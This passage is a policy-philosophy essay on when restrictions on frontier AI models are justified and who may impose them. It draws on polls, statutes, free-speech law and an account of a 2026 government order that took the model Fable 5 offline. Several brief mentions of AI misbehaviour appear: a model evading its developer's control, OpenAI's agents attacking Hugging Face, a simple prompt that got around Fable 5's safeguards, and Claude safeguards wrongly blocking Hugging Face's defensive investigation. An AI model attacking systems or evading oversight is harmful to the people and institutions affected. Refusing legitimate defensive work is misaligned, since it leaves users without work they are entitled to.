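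Polls also mostly record what people think before they have studied a subject. A citizens' assembly tries to remedy this: people chosen by lot question experts who disagree, then make joint recommendations. Belgium convened one on AI in early 2024, with 60 residents meeting over three weekends. They discussed the place of AI in European society as a whole, so their work can't show whether informed citizens would accept a review before the release of a frontier model. An assembly on that narrower question would provide much better evidence than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

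### The interest that statutes name

Legislators have had to define the interest more exactly than pollsters do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

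California's SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also specifies what the model has to do:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
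- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Hardly anyone would deny that the public has an interest in preventing the incidents on California's list. The EU's definition is broader, which leaves more room for disagreement. Two people may both value fundamental rights and still disagree about whether a model that produces offensive political satire threatens those rights or helps people exercise them. California's narrow definition avoids most such disputes, but it leaves out harms that many people care about. An incident that kills 40 people falls below the death threshold that triggers the law's duties, but the public still has an interest in preventing that incident and much smaller ones.

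Both laws cover serious harm to many people, including people who never chose to use the model. California's third item also matches what Americans told AP-NORC, because a model that evades its developer and user is no longer under human control.

In one respect these statutes are stronger evidence than a poll, because legislators had to agree on a text, listen to opponents and vote in public. But companies took part in that process, as OpenAI did in Europe, so Green would want to know whether citizens recognise the interest apart from the statute. The polls suggest that citizens do recognise an interest in human control and in protection from cyberattacks.

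Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, which opponents can cite as a sign that limits on AI lack general recognition. Supporters can reply, following Green, that private interests may be holding back a good that people are already aware of. This reply is open to abuse because supporters of any failed bill can blame private interests. Supporters of limits therefore need separate evidence that people are aware of the good and that private interests obstructed it.

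### How good is the inference?

Someone who argues from this evidence that the public generally recognises an interest in limiting frontier AI has to deal with several objections.

People may not be paying attention. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 43% had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, while 24% had heard little or nothing. Views can also change quickly on a subject people have only begun to consider. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

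But ignorance doesn't explain the support for regulation. Among people who used AI many times in the past month or almost every day, 63% said that government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who never used it. Green also required only that citizens be able to understand the interest at stake, not that they be well informed. A person can recognise an interest in keeping hospitals safe from hackers without knowing how a model finds software flaws, though she is in a worse position to say whether a particular safeguard works.

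Democrats and Republicans differ on some questions about AI, though less than on many other issues in American politics. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought government had regulated it too little. The gap was smaller when the AI Policy Institute asked about more specific measures, with 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferring required review to voluntary review. Green did not say what percentage makes recognition general. A majority in both parties is a reasonable minimum, since an interest that only one party acknowledges is hard to describe as one that people share as members of a public. Support for required review clearly meets this standard, and so does the view that AI is developing too quickly, though only narrowly among Republicans.

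Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are and how soon they could occur. This matters to whether a limit is wise, but it doesn't show that the interest lacks recognition. People who disagree about whether a new drug is dangerous can agree that someone should test it before pharmacies sell it, and their disagreement is one reason to test it. The public seems to want scientists to settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans would most like international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies in fourth place. But if scientists disagree, the public's deference to them can't settle how to judge a particular model.

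The most serious objection is that people may agree on an end without agreeing on any means to it. Green similarly wrote in section 154 that people often "assimilate a practical idea in respect of one of its implications" and neglect the rest. Christian societies, he thought, had accepted that nobody may enslave another person but had paid little attention to whether a free person could make use of his freedom. Americans may likewise want AI under human control and still reject the inspections, delays and higher prices that this could require.

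Americans disagree about who should act. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulation, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 67% distrusted the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to develop it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats, who favor regulation more than Republicans do, had also come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. In September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

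Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, helps explain how these answers fit together. He treats power as sociologically legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. He argues that good performance alone can't produce this belief, and that law can show people who made a decision and why, and give them ways to object, but can't manufacture trust. Legitimacy in this sense is recognition of an authority, whereas Green's test concerns recognition of an interest. A person can recognise the public's interest in controlling AI and still think that the present government has no right to decide which models she may use.

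### What people recognise

How widely people recognise the interest depends on how one describes it. If it is only an interest in AI that benefits society, nearly everyone will recognise it, but that recognition can't support any particular limit, because a developer who wants immediate release and a campaigner who wants a ban both claim to serve it.

If the interest that justifies limits on AI is preventing human extinction, everyone shares it, but far fewer people think that AI threatens human survival. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in the autumn of 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73%, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer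 systems.

The interest with the best claim to general recognition lies between these two. It is public safety from severe harm that the most capable models could do to many people at once, through cyberattacks, weapons or a loss of human control. Large majorities in both parties in the United States acknowledge at least part of this interest. People already accept checks on medicines and aircraft for a similar reason, and legislators in California and the EU have written versions of it into law. For the rest of the world, there is good evidence only that people support regulating AI in general.

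Of the ways to protect that interest, a mandatory check before release has the strongest support, because most people still favour it after hearing about the drawbacks. Slowing AI development is also popular, but people may mean anything from a short delay to a halt in training. A ban loses most of its support when people can choose safeguards instead.

General recognition of limits on AI does not automatically extend to an order against a particular model. Four in five people in Verasight's survey would let the federal government block a system if someone found that it posed a risk. But no poll on AI in general can settle whether Fable 5 posed a risk serious enough to justify withdrawing it.

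## From a public interest to a justified restriction

Almost everyone recognises a public interest in road safety, but that interest alone doesn't tell a town council whether to set the speed limit at 20 or 30 miles an hour, or whether to ban cars from the high street. In the same way, people can cite the public's interest in safety from frontier models in support of a reporting duty, a review or a ban. The case for any particular restriction needs five premises:

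1. The interest at stake is a public one.
2. The developer's conduct threatens that interest.
3. The restriction would reduce the threat.
4. No milder measure would reduce it as well.
5. The cost of the restriction is proportionate to what it achieves.

If all five are true, the restriction is justified on its merits, though someone still needs the authority to impose it.

### What an opponent can deny

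Few opponents of a restriction deny that safety from severe harm is a public interest. They are more likely to point out that open research, privacy and competition are public interests too. This is consistent with the first premise, which doesn't require safety to be the only public interest. Any harm to those other interests counts against the restriction.

The second premise is about what causes harm, not who is to blame, so a developer doesn't refute it by objecting that criminals do the harm and the developer only makes a tool. A shop that sells fireworks to children endangers them without lighting a fuse. A developer's own agents can also do the harm, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

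Opponents also say that the evidence of a threat is too weak. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found it unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. Since then, the flaws that Mythos reportedly found have strengthened the evidence of a threat to computer systems. The evidence about biological weapons is less direct. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic has disclosed that people used Claude in ways that could help develop such weapons, but such use falls short of producing a working weapon.

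The third premise is false if criminals can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere. How often this happens depends on how far other models lag behind, and researchers have begun to measure that lag.

The premise that no milder measure would suffice is hard to defend because several are usually available. AI Frontiers points out that banks can block payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. It isn't enough for a defender to reply that none of these would work as well as the restriction, because a complete ban nearly always prevents more harm than anything milder. Suppose that a ban would remove 90% of a risk and a review 80%. The ban passes that test, but its defender still has to show that removing the extra 10% justifies all the additional burden of a ban over a review.

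The costs and benefits of a restriction are hard to compare because its cost is fairly certain and the harm it would prevent is not. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If that chance is 1% a year, the restriction prevents an expected loss of $5 billion a year, which is well above its cost. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only $50 million a year and isn't worth the money. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of an event that has never happened.

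A defender of the restriction can fairly answer that governments accept this kind of uncertainty whenever they prepare for a war or a pandemic, and that waiting for a good estimate may mean waiting for the disaster. But this argument alone would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster, so the defender should at least have to provide evidence of how the harm would come about.

### Harm, proportionality and scrutiny

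John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may compel an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill denied that such harm always justifies compulsion. He thought, for example, that society should not intervene when the winner of a competitive examination harms the losers. On this view, translators who lose customers to a new model are harmed, but that alone does not justify forbidding the model.

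Mill's discussion of poisons is closer to the dispute about dangerous models. He thought the state could rightly ban poisons if their only use was murder, but they also have useful ones that a ban would prevent. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because legitimate buyers would always pay more and sometimes get nothing. A company can keep a register like Mill's if it runs a model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights, because people copy them from one another.

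European courts use a proportionality test that follows the five premises more closely. A measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well, and its burdens must not be out of proportion to the aim. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol, and defended the rule partly as consumer protection. The European Court of Justice held that a label stating the alcohol content would protect consumers well enough.

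The court is more lenient where legislators have wide discretion, as in farm policy. In *Fedesa* (1990), it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock and said it would overturn such measures only if they were manifestly inappropriate. How much a European government would have to prove to justify limiting frontier models therefore depends partly on how much discretion the court allows it.

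American courts first choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how much the government must show. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the two upper levels. The lowest is the lenient treatment that the milk-price law received in *Nebbia*.

| Level | Usual subject | Government's interest | Fit between rule and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | Legitimate | Reasonable connection |
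| Intermediate scrutiny | Speech rules that ignore content | Important | Substantial connection, even if a milder rule exists |
| Strict scrutiny | Speech rules that depend on content | Compelling | Narrow tailoring |

At the lowest level of scrutiny, the government can win without showing that milder measures would fail. Under strict scrutiny, it will probably lose if a milder measure would work equally well. The level of scrutiny for a limit on releasing a model depends largely on whether release counts as speech.

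### Whether publishing a model is speech

The dispute goes back to encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules at the time required him to get permission to share it, which the State Department refused for both the source code and the paper explaining it. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999) an appeals court panel held that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

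A developer who persuades a court that code is speech may still lose. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But the court said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. A year later, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

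Rozenshtein argues that model weights don't get even this much protection:

1. Courts protected source code because people use it to express ideas to one another.
2. Not even an expert can read ideas in the billions of numbers that make up a model, which serve mainly to tell a computer what to do.
3. So publishing weights is not, in general, speech.

Rozenshtein also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's warning against defining expression too broadly. Giving someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock a form of speech. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use an AI model, as they have a right to play a video game, but most of them can use a model without having its weights.

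Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, rejects the second step, noting that a digital image is also a set of numbers that nobody can understand without a decoder. He argues that weights are data representing a body of human speech, and that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose what to train on. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

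The comparison with an image is a good reply to the point about unreadable numbers, but it barely addresses function. A decoder reproduces a picture that somebody made, whereas a model can also be used to break into a computer. Paradis's argument is most persuasive against a government ban on a model for the political opinions in its output, and much weaker against a limit that applies only to models able to attack a hospital's network.

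Some later analysts have sided with Rozenshtein. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies sharing weights as conduct.

Analysts disagree more about whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) both argue that much of it is protected speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it is not anyone's protected speech. The first court to face the issue said it was "not prepared" to decide that such output was speech, and the parties then settled.

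Examiners in safety reviews usually judge a model by the text it produces, so a court could treat a mandatory test as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think some limits would survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher consider AI-assisted biological weapons a close analogy to that case but suspect that some judges would find a loss of human control too abstract.

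*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech, since it is unclear whether weights are speech. According to Mark and Scher, courts have required four safeguards when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden of proof that falls on the government. These would make it harder for officials to suppress models over viewpoints they dislike, a danger that The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* identifies in the Fable 5 order. They would also add little burden, and a fair scheme would need them even if weights were plainly not speech.

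### A licence, a review and a ban

Suppose first that training a model using more than 10^26 operations requires a licence. Its advantage is that the rule applies early enough to require security before there is a model to steal.

The case for a training licence is weakest in its premise that the developer's conduct threatens the public. When the company applies, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The amount of computation is a rough sign of danger, so the rule would delay some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. The rule also selects models by size, which is one of Paradis's objections. If the concern is what customers might do with a finished model, a review after training would be less restrictive and better informed. A training licence is easiest to defend if it requires protection against theft and a testing plan, but doesn't require the developer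 to prove in advance that the model will be safe.

A review before release gives examiners an actual model to test. It is also fairly mild, since it delays safe models and stops only dangerous ones. Even AI Frontiers, which supports restrictions only as a last resort, allows for mandatory outside evaluations before release if necessary. The developer would share the results with government institutes and explain its decision. Whether anyone other than the developer should be able to block a release remains in dispute.

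The premise that a review would reduce the threat is weaker, because examiners can't test everything and users find new abilities after release. The standard for blocking a model also matters. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a bill that Anthropic has shown to US lawmakers. If outside evaluators found an imminent threat, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The threat would have to be of roughly the kind and scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic.

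This procedure has most of the safeguards that courts look for in a licence. But "imminent" is a strict standard. Even if a model gave a great deal of help to people who wanted to build a weapon but hadn't started, a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent.

A ban on publishing weights could apply to any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network without human help. The argument for such a ban is that milder measures mostly fail once weights are public. Anthropic could close accounts and improve its safeguards after the misuse it disclosed, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies people already have.

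The case for the ban is weaker when weighed against what people would lose. People can inspect an open model, adapt it to their own work and use it without sending private data to a developer. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 modified versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Cybersecurity defenders use open models too. According to CBS News, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on Claude models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. In July, more than 70 companies signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

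Anthropic also says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, though Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* makes a milder proposal, under which developers that want antitrust protection for cooperating on security would agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

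### The same capability elsewhere

A restriction on releasing a model can prevent only the marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk if the developer releases the model and the risk if it doesn't. Suppose that criminals have a 10% chance of shutting down a region's hospitals this year with the models they already have, and an 11% chance with a new one. Withholding the new model then lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

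When the government ordered Fable 5 offline, Anthropic objected that other deployed models already offered the capability in question, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, the order took the model away from everyone and left attackers about as capable as before.

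A ban on open weights should be assessed by comparing new models with those whose weights are already public, since closed models come with monitoring. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

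The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures place it within one generation of American frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated it roughly level with the best publicly available models of early 2026, which fits the institute's estimate.

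Hedlin thinks the gap is narrowing. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that it is probably widening, but compares open models with the ones that frontier developers use internally, so both could be right. The second claim is worth checking because danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it.

The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. If hospitals and banks can repair their worst flaws in three months, a limit that keeps a new capability from attackers for four months is well worth having. If repairs take two years, attackers will have an equally capable open model long before the defenders finish. The institute's estimate covers only cyber capabilities. The lag could be quite different for biological weapons, and a vaccine takes longer to distribute than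 a software update.

The marginal-risk objection also becomes misleading if every developer relies on it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and ten developers each publish a slightly better model that adds one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference, but together they have doubled the risk to 20%. A rule that bound all ten would prevent the whole increase.

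The objection that foreign releases will continue regardless has more force against a ban in one country, since an American rule would not bind Moonshot. But those releases may not be inevitable. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

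The best argument for a ban is that publication is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Khawam (2026) starts from this irreversibility in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and AI Frontiers largely concedes it despite opposing such bans.

Waiting can be better even when publishing now has a positive expected value. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5. A six-month delay reduces the benefit of a safe model to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 8 = +7.6 if tests during the delay would reveal any danger, but only +2.6 if they would reveal nothing. With these invented numbers, waiting is better if the tests would catch more than 38% of dangerous models.

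This supports a delay with serious testing, not a permanent ban. It also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model during the delay. If a rival publishes one after four months, the loss occurs anyway, and the delay has only reduced the benefits.

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge forbade publication because of the danger to life. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing the sources for the design. The harm the judge feared may well have been irreversible, but his order could no longer prevent it.

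Restrictions can have lasting effects as well. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential tools from a few companies, and customers who have built their work around those tools may find it hard to leave. Still, a legislature can repeal a ban, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it.

A ban is therefore easiest to justify for a model far more capable than any whose weights are public, because publishing it would add a large risk that nobody could later remove. If comparable weights are already public, the risk is just as permanent, but banning one more model would hardly reduce it. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so a capability threshold fixed in a statute could soon cover models that anyone can download from abroad. A legislature could instead apply the ban only to models more capable than the best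 open one, and lift it for a model once an open equivalent appears. But foreign developers would then control the threshold, since each stronger model they published would raise it.

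## Who may act on the public interest

Suppose an electrician correctly believes the wiring in her neighbour's house is about to start a fire. She may warn him and report the danger to the council, but she may not let herself in and cut off his power. A council inspector may do so because he has authority that she lacks, although her reasons for acting are just as good and she may know more about wiring.

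A restriction on a frontier model can be a good one and still come from someone who had no right to impose it. People who claim authority over AI developers appeal to democratic authorisation, better decisions or emergency. A wiring inspector could defend his authority on the same grounds. He could say that an elected council gave it to him, that most householders are safer following his instructions than judging their own wiring, or, if the house is already burning, that there is no time to ask anyone. The emergency defence would also excuse an electrician who acted without any official authority.

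### Three grounds of authority

People disagree about which risks are worth taking, and someone has to decide. Under democratic authorisation, a legislature decides, and everyone has an equal vote in choosing it. People who think an AI statute is mistaken still have a reason to accept it, because they had the same say as its supporters. Officials have only the authority that the legislature grants them.

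Even an elected president needs legal authority to act on the public interest. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

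In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if the people subject to it do better at what they already have reason to do by treating its directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement. A developer already has reason to avoid endangering other people as well as to make money.

Suppose a developer would decide correctly on 80 of its next 100 releases by using its own judgement, and on 90 by always obeying a reviewer. On Raz's account, the reviewer has a good claim to authority over those releases. A reviewer who would get only 70 right has no such claim, unless its mistakes are much less serious, for instance because they are mostly delays to safe models while the developer's are mostly releases of dangerous ones.

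Raz accepted that authority can vary from person to person. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and a developer could say the same about its own model. But a developer, unlike a disinterested pharmacologist, makes money from the product. It also can't see what its rivals are about to release, and Raz thought governments often do better than individuals when people need to coordinate. He later added that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets his standard, which is difficult if the authority's methods are secret.

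The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that giving good directions doesn't entitle anyone to obedience. A financial adviser might manage a client's savings far better than the client does, but she can't order him to save. If Darwall is right, expertise is a reason for a legislature to give someone authority, but the expert has no authority until the legislature acts.

John Locke gave a classic defence of emergency power in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Legislatures are slow and can't foresee everything, so he thought a ruler may sometimes act for the public good without legal permission, or even against the law. One of his examples was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. By the same reasoning, the power covers only what the danger requires and ends once there is time to consult a legislature or a court.

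### How the government took Fable 5 offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

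The order is only a limited barrier to licensing. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, but the order leaves intact any existing powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

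At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before it could give foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

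The letter gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by that evening, and understood the method to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps.

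Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

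The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. According to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

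Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it refused harmless programming requests more often too. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models, and staff and computing power for the tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* said Lutnick's conditions seemed to be what Anthropic had to accept to get back online.

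### GPT-5.6, the framework and the accord

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

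OpenAI complied on 26 June but wrote that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. After further tests by CAISI, the company announced on 7 July that everyone would get access on 9 July. A source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about timing rested entirely with the companies.

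The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In October, with the framework still unpublished, Conner noted that outsiders did not know whether it would prevent a developer from sharing a model with other governments.

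On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page document imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

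After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of these promises. Besides hiring auditors, the companies are to form their internal teams and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim for their board committees to meet to review compliance, according to CNA.

An auditor hired under the accord has only the authority the company gives it. It can report a failure to the board but can't stop a release, and the accord doesn't prevent the company from replacing the auditor.

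### Whether the executive had the authority

The Commerce Department claimed that Congress gave it authority over Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's June letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

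Using Fable 5 may not involve an export, which is a difficulty for the government. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to an American server, the customer receives an answer but the model stays on the server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's own export bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes confirm powers that agencies already have.

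Legion, the customer that sued, argued that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority. Under Jackson's framework, the president's power was at its strongest if the 2018 Act covers remote access, and doubtful if it doesn't.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A way around Fable 5's safeguards would be as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Moscow, but the order covered only foreign nationals. It stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. This suggests that officials used the power they had, and that Congress had not written it for such a case.

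The government needed no statute to make its request to OpenAI if the company was free to refuse, but the Center for American Progress doubted that any developer was still free to do so. At a hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). If OpenAI complied because it feared those tools, the government's authority over GPT-5.6 depended on its authority to use them.

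On Raz's ground, the government had some advantages over the developers. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model, and CAISI tests models from more than one company. Kessler told Congress that the Fable 5 order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because an is-informed letter doesn't require that.

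Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, doubted that the government knew enough to make these decisions well. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that he knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which gained from quick releases, but he also called the government's security concerns serious and legitimate. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter, which is itself a problem for anyone who relies on Raz.

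Emergency is the justification that best fits the government's action on the evening of 12 June. If officials believed that a simple request could give Mythos's hacking abilities to hundreds of millions of users, they had reason to act first and argue about the statute later. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. But Anthropic said the same night that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials could probably have checked this claim within days, yet the order stayed in force for 18 days.

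The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse in some ways than an open one. Cato dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but observes that the agency at least works within limits set by Congress and must decide on technical grounds, protections that a developer lacks if it displeases the White House.

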